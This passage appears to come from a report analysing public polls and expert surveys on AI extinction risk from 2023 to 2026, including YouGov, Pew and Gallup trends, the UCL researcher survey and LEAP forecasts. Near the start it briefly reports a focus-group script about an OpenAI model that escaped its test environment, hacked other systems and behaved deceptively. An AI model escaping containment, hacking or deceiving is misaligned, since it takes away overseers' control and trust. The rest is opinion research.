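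Some of those people are not frightened, because they don't believe the people giving the warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

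For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, so the improvement can't be credited to the incident alone. Focus groups are also too small to show how common such reactions are. A proper test would give randomly chosen people the same warning from an executive, an independent scientist or a news report.

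The July groups also supported all six policies that Engagious described, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People can favour strict rules for AI because they worry about jobs, privacy or children, so support for regulation is a poor measure of belief in extinction risk.

### The issue-attention cycle

Even a warning that works may not hold attention for long. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed that public interest in many problems passes through five stages, whether or not anyone solves them:

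1. Experts or campaigners are alarmed, but most of the public has not noticed.
2. Dramatic events bring the problem to public attention, and people are confident that society can fix it.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from many of them.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem drops out of sight, with occasional returns of interest.

Interest declines in the fourth stage because some people become discouraged, some feel threatened by the changes a solution would bring and prefer to avoid the subject, and others get bored (summarized in Simonpoli, 2023). By then a newer issue is usually competing for their attention.

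Downs thought the cycle applied mainly to problems that most people don't suffer from, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that aren't exciting in themselves. Extinction risk fits the first two conditions fairly well but the third badly, because machines that escape and hack companies make exciting news. Each new incident could restart the cycle.

To test the theory on AI, researchers would need monthly counts of extinction stories and several years of answers to identical questions about belief, worry and priority. The theory would gain support if AI rose on the list of important problems after a burst of coverage and then fell while people still thought the risk was real. If AI fell because people had come to believe the risk was small, that would not be the fatigue Downs described. AI staying high on the list for years would count against the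 theory. Pollsters could also ask people who had stopped following the subject whether they felt hopeless, uncomfortable or bored.

On extinction, the American public does not seem to have got past the first stage in 2023. Hardly anyone ranked AI as the country's top problem, so there was no peak in priority to decline from. Coverage may have risen and fallen. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek, Wilson gave his impression, without a count, that existential risk had "mostly dropped out of major media conversations". A monthly breakdown of the articles collected by Allaham and colleagues, which cover 34 months, could show whether he was right up to October 2024.

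Critics of Downs say that he overlooked how related issues can keep a problem in view. Stories about jobs or children could keep AI in the news long after editors lose interest in extinction, so a count of all AI stories would miss the decline. Public concern can also have results even if it later fades. Research on the American government found that it created and reorganised agencies most actively during or just after a peak of public concern. Researchers can use the burst of coverage in September 2026 to test Downs's cycle again if pollsters keep asking the same questions after the headlines stop.

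## Public opinion from 2024 to August 2026: worry returns but ranks low

Most polls about AI are taken only once, and Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data over several years is rare. The best series on extinction is YouGov's question about AI ending the human race. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about this. The share fell to 36% by the end of 2024 and was back at 45% by spring 2026, but few voters treated AI as a priority. These polls covered only Americans.

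### YouGov's question, 2023 to 2026

YouGov has kept the wording almost unchanged, asking how concerned people are that AI could bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". These are the readings, in percentages and percentage points:

| Dates | Sample | At least somewhat concerned | Change | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | | |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | −3 | 3.2 |
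| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | −4 | 5.0 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | −3 | 5.7 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | +1 | 5.7 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | +6 | 5.7 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | +2 | 5.5 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the two polls' squared margins of error. For two polls with margins of 4 points each, that is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7 points. YouGov (2023) gave no margin for the November 2023 poll, so the table uses assumed margins of 3 points for that poll and 1 point for the much larger April poll.

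Of the six changes, only the rise between March and June 2025, which YouGov (2025) reported as growing concern, passes the test. It passes by 0.3 points, and because YouGov rounds its percentages, the unrounded rise may have been closer to 5 points than 6. A news story about any single change would have rested on weak evidence.

The evidence for the longer-term changes is much stronger. Worry fell 10 points from April 2023 to the end of 2024, with a margin of error of about 4, then rose 9 points by spring 2026, with a margin of 5.5. Measuring the rise from the lowest reading exaggerates it a little, but the average of the last two polls is 7.5 points above the average of the two before them, with a margin of about 4. Worry therefore seems to have fallen and come back, at least among the people YouGov reaches. The polls can't show exactly when it began to rise again, or whether Americans were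 more or less worried in 2026 than in 2023.

YouGov's use of an opt-in panel matters less for a trend than for a single figure. If the panel attracts people who are unusually anxious about technology, it probably did so every year, so most of that error cancels out when polls from different years are compared.

The share of people unconcerned about the danger also fell. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 49% were not very or not at all concerned, while 37% were concerned. By the following spring, the unconcerned share had fallen to 38%, and the share who weren't sure had risen from 15% to 18%.

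Earlier questions may have raised the concern people expressed about extinction in the latest poll. In the results YouGov (2026) published, the extinction question comes last, after several about conscious AI and one about whether to trust military leaders or AI with decisions about deadly force. People who have just thought about machines killing people may be more likely to express concern about extinction. In March 2025, the extinction question came after one about people losing work to AI. But the effect is probably small, because YouGov's two polls in April 2023 gave the same result with very different questions beforehand.

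The cause of the dip is unclear. People may have tried chatbots, found them harmless and relaxed, but worry later returned even as use kept growing. The share of Americans who used AI tools at least occasionally rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% at the end of that year, according to YouGov, and to 65% by spring 2026. In YouGov's late-2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall, so knowing more about AI doesn't seem to have calmed people.

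Extinction worry may partly follow people's general mood about AI. In March 2024, 42% of respondents expected AI to have negative effects on society (YouGov, 2024). That share fell to 34% by December, rose to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and stood at 46% in spring 2026. Answers to the extinction question followed roughly the same path. People who have come to dislike AI because of fake videos or lost jobs may answer every question about it more pessimistically, including the one about extinction.

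### How one sample can give two answers

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo how likely several futures were. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) lists the shares who called each one somewhat or very likely:

- 64%: AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can
- 63%: AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it
- 61%: AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence
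- 60%: AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems such as cancer and climate change
- 53%: AI will destroy humanity

The 53% and 61% add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the sample must have called both outcomes likely. At least 24% must have said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably become too intellectually advanced to control.

Some of these people may have been consistent, because "somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning and the statements had no time frame. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI never overtakes people and a 35% chance that it destroys humanity might call both somewhat likely without contradicting themselves.

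AI also doesn't have to be smarter than people to be dangerous. Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote the Android Central column, insisted that "machinery is not intelligent" but said he would have answered mostly as the majority did. He expected scammers and propagandists to use AI until society broke down. A respondent who pictured AI controlling nuclear weapons could have given the same two answers.

Acquiescence probably explains some of the overlap too. All five statements won a majority, whether hopeful, frightening or dismissive, as we would expect if a fair number of people agreed with whatever they read. The dismissive statement also contained two claims, so someone who felt sure that AI would keep improving might have agreed with it without thinking much about the second.

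The poll can't show how much each of these matters. A better poll would have respondents divide 100% among outcomes that can't happen together, as the ESPAI surveys do. Until someone runs one, the 53% is weak evidence that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

Other wordings from the same year gave much lower figures. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult US citizens to choose up to three most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Depending on the question, polls taken within about four months could therefore suggest that 16%, 43% or 53% of Americans feared extinction from AI. The 16% chose AI over other dangers, the 43% said they were concerned about it causing extinction, and the 53% called that likely without being asked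 to compare AI with other dangers.

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41% were at least somewhat concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI doing it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the first figure should have been much higher, because nuclear weapons are a technology and in 2023, 66% of Americans were concerned that they would end humanity. People seem to respond to the danger named in the question, and to think of few specific dangers when it says only "a technology".

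### Belief without priority

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. As Jain reported, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. The 27% is about half the 53% in Yahoo's poll seven months earlier. The gap is probably due to differences in sample and questionnaire, since concern in YouGov's series was steady over roughly the same period.

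A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, and about 2% thought it likely and did rank AI there. So around 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Because of rounding, the first figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even at the top of that range, believing that AI will probably kill everyone made little difference to which issues voters cared about most.

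Extinction also ranks low among worries about AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned about it, while between 37% and 63% were very concerned about each of the fifteen other harms in the poll, including deepfakes and surveillance.

There are at least four explanations for the gap between belief and priority, and more than one could be right.

One possible explanation is that the belief is shallow. Many people have never considered whether AI could end humanity until a pollster brings it up, and an answer made up on the spot won't change how they vote. The contradictory answers in the Yahoo poll and the weak link between belief and priority in The Argument's poll both fit this explanation. In the discussion that Jain's article describes, the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, said that opinion on AI was still forming and "nothing is stable or stagnant."

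However, people don't invent all their opinions about AI on the spot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel survey that questioned mostly the same Americans in February–March and again in June–July 2026. Their views on whether AI would be good or bad for the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two waves (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The correlation for how often they said they used AI was 0.66. If people's general view of AI is about as stable as their account of their own behaviour, most of them must have something like a real opinion. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, which people have thought about less, so their opinions on that may be less stable.

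Another explanation, from Jain, is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compared it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis to make AI a leading issue.

In several polls, people expected AI to affect others more than themselves. In spring 2026, 61% told YouGov that AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% said the same of their own lives. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% said the same of the risk to the average American.

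Distance in time could have the same effect. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, while 22% thought so for the next 50. Voters who expect disaster decades from now may reasonably want this year's candidates to talk about more immediate problems, such as rent. Pollsters could test this by asking everyone who calls extinction likely when they expect it, then comparing the priorities of those who say ten years with those who say fifty.

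People may also feel helpless. Someone who believes that nothing can stop AI companies has no reason to vote on the issue, however frightened they are. There is little evidence for this explanation. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 57% of Americans thought the world was moving too fast for them to keep up, and 79% worried that the government had no plan for whole industries losing their workers. Those answers sound like helplessness, but they concern the pace of change and job losses, not extinction risk.

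Support for regulation is some evidence that people have not given up, since those who had would have little reason to ask for rules. The share who told YouGov that AI should be "much more regulated" rose from 34% at the end of 2024 to 48% in spring 2026, when another 27% wanted somewhat more regulation. But some may want rules without expecting to get them, since only 22% of Americans trusted politicians to use technology responsibly in YouGov's poll on technology.

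Finally, people have more pressing needs. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), from August, found that 96% of young people were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities, including 40% who were extremely concerned. When people can pick only two top issues, they will usually choose a problem that costs them money every week over one that may never arrive. Blue Rose Research adds that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, with AI as a new tool for a system already rigged for the elite. If so, some of the people who chose the cost of living or jobs were partly thinking about AI, and the 6% understates how much AI matters in politics, though probably not how much extinction does.

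Pressing needs such as rent can explain why AI ranks low overall, but not why people who expected extinction ranked it hardly any higher than people who didn't, since both groups have those needs. If the first group had believed firmly that extinction was coming soon, more of them should have ranked AI highly. The most plausible explanation for this part of the gap is that they held the belief weakly or thought extinction was far off. The evidence is slim, though, because it comes from one poll in which only about 60 people both expected extinction and ranked AI highly.

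### A wider souring on AI

Americans' feelings about AI in general have been getting worse, and most of the polling on this has nothing to do with extinction. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

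| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national increase in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, and the total has barely changed since. Over the same period, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park concentrate on the young, but the fall among the older group is almost as large and has continued every year, so it is unlikely to be chance. Nobody seems to have studied why this older group is worrying less.

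Pew's figures don't show the dip that YouGov found in 2024. Pew recruits its panel at random, which would normally be a reason to trust it over YouGov, but both results can be true because the polls asked about different things. Someone can stop worrying about extinction and still be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, found that concern dipped and recovered in a pattern more like YouGov's, though with a later low point. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in the last year, ending two years of improvement. Adults aged 18 to 29 again changed most. Their trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

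The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. Gallup's figure was lower, at 39%, but Gallup also let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, while Quinnipiac offered only "more harm" or "more good". Both polls changed in the same direction, and the gap between their figures is weak evidence of a difference in opinion.

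More people also think AI is moving too fast. In the same week as The Argument's poll, YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought AI was advancing too fast, 22% about right and 1% too slow. In 2023 polls with a similar middle option, between 33% and 49% wanted slower development or thought it was too fast. The wordings differ, but YouGov offered a middle option, so its 65% wasn't inflated by the lack of one, as some 2023 results were.

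### Jobs and electricity

Much of this unease is about work. All three pollsters found that a growing majority expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The share rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's. Pew found a larger increase among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, which fits with their growing concern about AI overall.

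Here too, people were more pessimistic about others than about themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, less than half the share of Americans who expected fewer jobs. The share of workers with this concern had risen from 21% in 2025.

Fear for jobs can't be the whole explanation. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting job losses rose slightly, from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while their general concern about AI fell. In YouGov's polls, the share who were very concerned about AI replacing jobs went from 48% in March 2025 to 45% a year later, while the share very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions rose from 47% to 57%. Worry about oversight is closer to the fear of losing control of AI, though most people who expressed it were probably thinking of banks, employers and insurers.

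Opposition to data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, has a more direct link to household bills. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% cited water use and 41% cited noise. Extinction wasn't among the three reasons listed, so the poll didn't measure how many also opposed data centers because they feared what AI might become.

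AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Americans were more concerned about AI than about meat production or air travel.

Annenberg's panel provides the best evidence on the reasons for the opposition because it followed the same people over time. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Opposition among Republicans rose from 39% to 54%. The overall rise of about 12 points far exceeds the margin of error, and it was almost the same among the 1,241 people who answered both waves.

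Over those four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The result was similar among people who took part in both waves. More negative views of AI in general are therefore a poor explanation for the sudden growth in opposition to data centers.

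## Experts from 2024 to mid-2026: wide disagreement between groups

Between 2024 and mid-2026, experts' answers about AI risk varied as widely as the public's. In one survey of AI researchers, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In a survey of people who lead efforts to prevent such disasters, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century was 25%. A journalist could report either figure as what experts think, but the two groups of respondents were very different and answered different questions.

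### What worries AI researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London (UCL) that reached more AI researchers than any earlier one. The team took 43,325 papers in four fields of AI, posted on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, and emailed 99,516 of their 165,226 authors, chosen at random. It sent two reminders and offered no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024 it collected 4,260 usable responses, about three quarters of them from people in universities and research organisations.

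The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. In its view, questions like those in the ESPAI surveys treat researchers as if they could foresee the future and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

The researchers sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories by hand, putting some replies in two or three. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%).

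In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the team's sorting, answered "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes too far, because people can be concerned about many things and name only one. She also pointed out that a larger group had written about controlling advanced AI or giving it the right goals.

The UCL team counted those replies separately, under "alignment and control" (4.0%). Three other categories overlap with fear of extinction: advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). All five categories add up to 12%, but this is an upper limit because one reply could count in several categories and many of these people may not have had extinction in mind. Merging categories would raise the totals for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of replies mentioned some form of bad or careless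 use.

A result of 3% on this question can be consistent with the 5% median from ESPAI. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% might still name crime as her main worry if she is almost certain that criminals will use AI to rob people this year. If every researcher thought as she does, ESPAI's median would be 5% and nobody in the UCL survey would name extinction as their main worry.

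ESPAI's 2023 results allow a rough check, since one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. If only people that pessimistic put extinction first, about 10% of researchers would do so, which is between the 3.4% who clearly did and the 12% who might have.

The UCL result is harder to reconcile with the idea that researchers act on their 5% estimate. Anyone who believed that figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths would almost have to name extinction, so most researchers evidently don't do both. They may have given the estimate without much conviction, or, like most people, they may worry more about harms they can already see. A survey that asked the same researchers both questions could help distinguish these explanations.

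The UCL respondents were generally positive about AI. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% versus 10%).

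### A dispute about methods, and the missing ESPAI round

Katja Grace, who runs ESPAI, thinks her methods are better than the UCL survey's. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she gave the response rates as 4% for UCL and 15% for ESPAI in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the people they emailed, so Grace's figure is the fairer comparison.

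She also complained that outsiders couldn't see how the team had chosen its population, that it had excluded 20% of completed questionnaires, and that it had apparently reported no efforts to address non-response bias. She wrote this in October 2025, and the 2026 paper answers part of it. The paper describes how the team found the authors, mentions the reminders, and says that the team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box. Unlike Grace, it doesn't compare respondents with non-respondents, although the team concedes that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. About 96% of invited researchers are missing from the sample, and its size does little to make up for that.

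The bias could be in either direction. Researchers who care about the social effects of AI may have been more willing to answer a survey from a centre for responsible innovation, and many of them consider extinction risk a distraction. Others may have replied because AI frightens them.

Grace's team ran a newer ESPAI round in 2024, which could help settle whether researchers have become more worried since 2023. AI Impacts' announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" but gives no probability of extinction. It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and the UCL team had finished collecting answers to its own survey by late July 2024. Before the results were out, Grace wrote that the median probability for extinction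 or something similar had "always been at least 5%" across survey years and question wordings.

### Optimists, and people who haven't heard the arguments

Pew Research Center published a comparison of AI experts and the public in April 2025. As O'Donovan and colleagues summarise it, Pew asked 1,013 experts how positive they felt about AI's effects on various parts of society and who should govern it. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. The UCL survey found a similar split. Researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms from a list (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime), but disagreed about the benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

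Optimism of this kind can coexist with serious worry. The UCL paper also cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who classed 41% of the scientists as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21% of the public. Someone who expects a pleasant future and someone who expects either a wonderful one or a catastrophe could give the same answer when asked whether AI will be good on balance.

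Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well AI experts knew the ideas that safety researchers use, and found that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which draws on his results, the experts fell into two camps. Those with a low p(doom) saw AI as a tool that people can control, and those with a high p(doom) saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

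Some experts may be unworried because they don't know the arguments, as safety advocates may conclude. It could equally be that experts who think of AI as a tool have little reason to read about systems that resist being switched off. Field's own experiment gives little support to the first explanation, since reading about AI safety barely changed experts' concern. A short text is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments isn't the only reason for experts' lack of concern.

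### People who lead work on the risk

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field. They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

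The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others had trouble with the term "disempowerment". One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad. Another wouldn't have counted a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. The people who gave the 25% figure therefore didn't mean a 25% chance that AI kills everyone.

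Attending a summit on AI risk selects for concern even more directly than a career in AI safety does, because organisers don't invite people who think the risk is negligible. People who worry about AI's current harms and think AGI is far off tend to call themselves AI ethicists and go to other events. The survey also left out anyone who didn't want their answers published.

Some people in the field objected that the invitations also favoured those close to the effective altruism movement over other groups, such as campaigners for a pause and the pessimists at MIRI. A broader guest list might therefore have raised the median. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but doubted that the essays and agenda they circulated beforehand changed many answers.

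When the same 59 people were asked where extra resources should go, they leaned very slightly towards putting less into preventing takeover by AI with the wrong goals (an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2). Forty-three wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. The question was about changes to existing effort, much of which already goes to misaligned AI, so someone who thinks AI takeover is likely could still have answered this way.

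### Forecasters on a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly surveys a group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It chose the experts for their standing in their fields. When it published the first results in late 2025, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and about a quarter of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group came from general think tanks, organisations specialising in severe AI risks, and critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute.

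The panel also included 60 superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their accuracy in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, regardless of their knowledge of AI. Another 1,400 people represented the American public. Most had been unusually engaged participants in previous studies, and the institute weighted their answers to match the population.

The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

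These percentages are high because even a single AI error that crashed an airliner would meet the threshold, and such an accident would be almost no evidence about the risk of human extinction.

Forecasters in the same wave also estimated the chance of a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people, within a five-year period. They gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

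Extinction from AI would nearly always count as such a disaster, so an expert who puts the chance of the disaster at 10% should put the chance of extinction no higher. Permanent human disempowerment would not count if people stayed alive, though ESPAI and the summit survey both included it.

To get a single estimate, a forecaster would have to weight each scenario by its probability. A hypothetical expert who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75% should put the probability of the disaster by 2100 at 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). If the expert instead thought rapid progress 80% likely, the estimate should be 8.4%.

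LEAP has not supplied those weights, although it seemed to in 2025, when the institute reported that its average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Readers pointed out that panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to reality. A panellist who was 90% sure that this share would be 25% should still have answered 25%. The institute corrected its wording.

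### Two more estimates, and the results together

In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three rounds in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

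That looks much gloomier than LEAP, whose experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of an event that kills at least 50 people by 2031. Much of the difference must come from wording. As Axios describes it, the Delphi study seems to count an AI that gains the ability to design a weapon, even if it never helps anyone use one, but LEAP would not count this.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also cites Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. In March 2026, its users' mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

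| Who answered | When | What they estimated or said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,718 authors of AI papers (UCL) | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worries them most about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| 1,580 authors at top AI venues (ESPAI) | 2024 | Pace and effects of advanced AI | "Unsafe, and sooner than we thought" |
| 1,013 AI experts (Pew) | Published 2025 | How positive AI's effects will be | More optimistic than the public |
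| AI experts (Field) | Published 2025 | Familiarity with safety ideas, and concern | The least familiar were the least concerned |
| 272 AI experts (Delphi study) | Late 2025 | Dangerous weapons capabilities, or harm that could kill millions, within five years | One in five |
| 59 leaders in existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
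| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | Median 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | The same event | Median 70% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

### How much comes from the question

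The estimates depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of 50 deaths by 2050, but only a 1% to 5% chance of hundreds of millions of deaths by the same date. Quoting the 62% as the chance of an "AI catastrophe" overstates the risk of what most people would picture by a factor of at least twelve.

The deadline in the question also affects estimates, but less when it is far off. In LEAP's rapid scenario, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2050 multiplied the median by five, and moving it from 2050 to 2100 doubled it. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the median was 5% whether the question covered the next hundred years or had no deadline. So a deadline of 2100 doesn't explain why one group answers 3% and another 25%.

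The summit survey and ESPAI's hundred-year question are the most comparable, since both cover extinction or permanent disempowerment over roughly the same period. The summit's median was 25%, five times ESPAI's 5%. Part of the gap exists because the summit figure includes causes other than AI. LEAP's median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid. If the summit attendees would have attributed the same share, their median for AI alone would be about 17%, still more than three times ESPAI's. The two and a half years of fast progress between the surveys may explain some of the remaining gap, but most of it probably comes from differences in who was surveyed.

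### How much comes from the people

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with framing and anchoring (the pull of whatever number a person sees first). The most worried group is not necessarily the best informed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience for Nate Soares's talk at Harvard had a median before the talk twice that of the summit attendees, although few of the audience called themselves experts. The survey question had no deadline, which would push answers up, but much of the difference must come from who chose to attend.

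Experts' employers and job titles may have little effect on their forecasts. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

By contrast, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that people at the top AI companies were more inclined than academics to believe in explosive growth once AI can do AI research. It was based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Its finding and LEAP's can both be true, because most of LEAP's industry group did not work at the leading companies. LEAP's questions in those waves were also mainly about ordinary measures of progress and use, on which the groups may disagree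 less. But with only 25 interviews, I would not put much weight on the difference between the groups.

In the same interviews, 20 of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In the UCL survey, hardly anyone mentioned anything similar. The interviewers had picked leading researchers and raised the subject with them, while the UCL team emailed randomly chosen authors and gave them a blank text box.

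### Disagreement that remains

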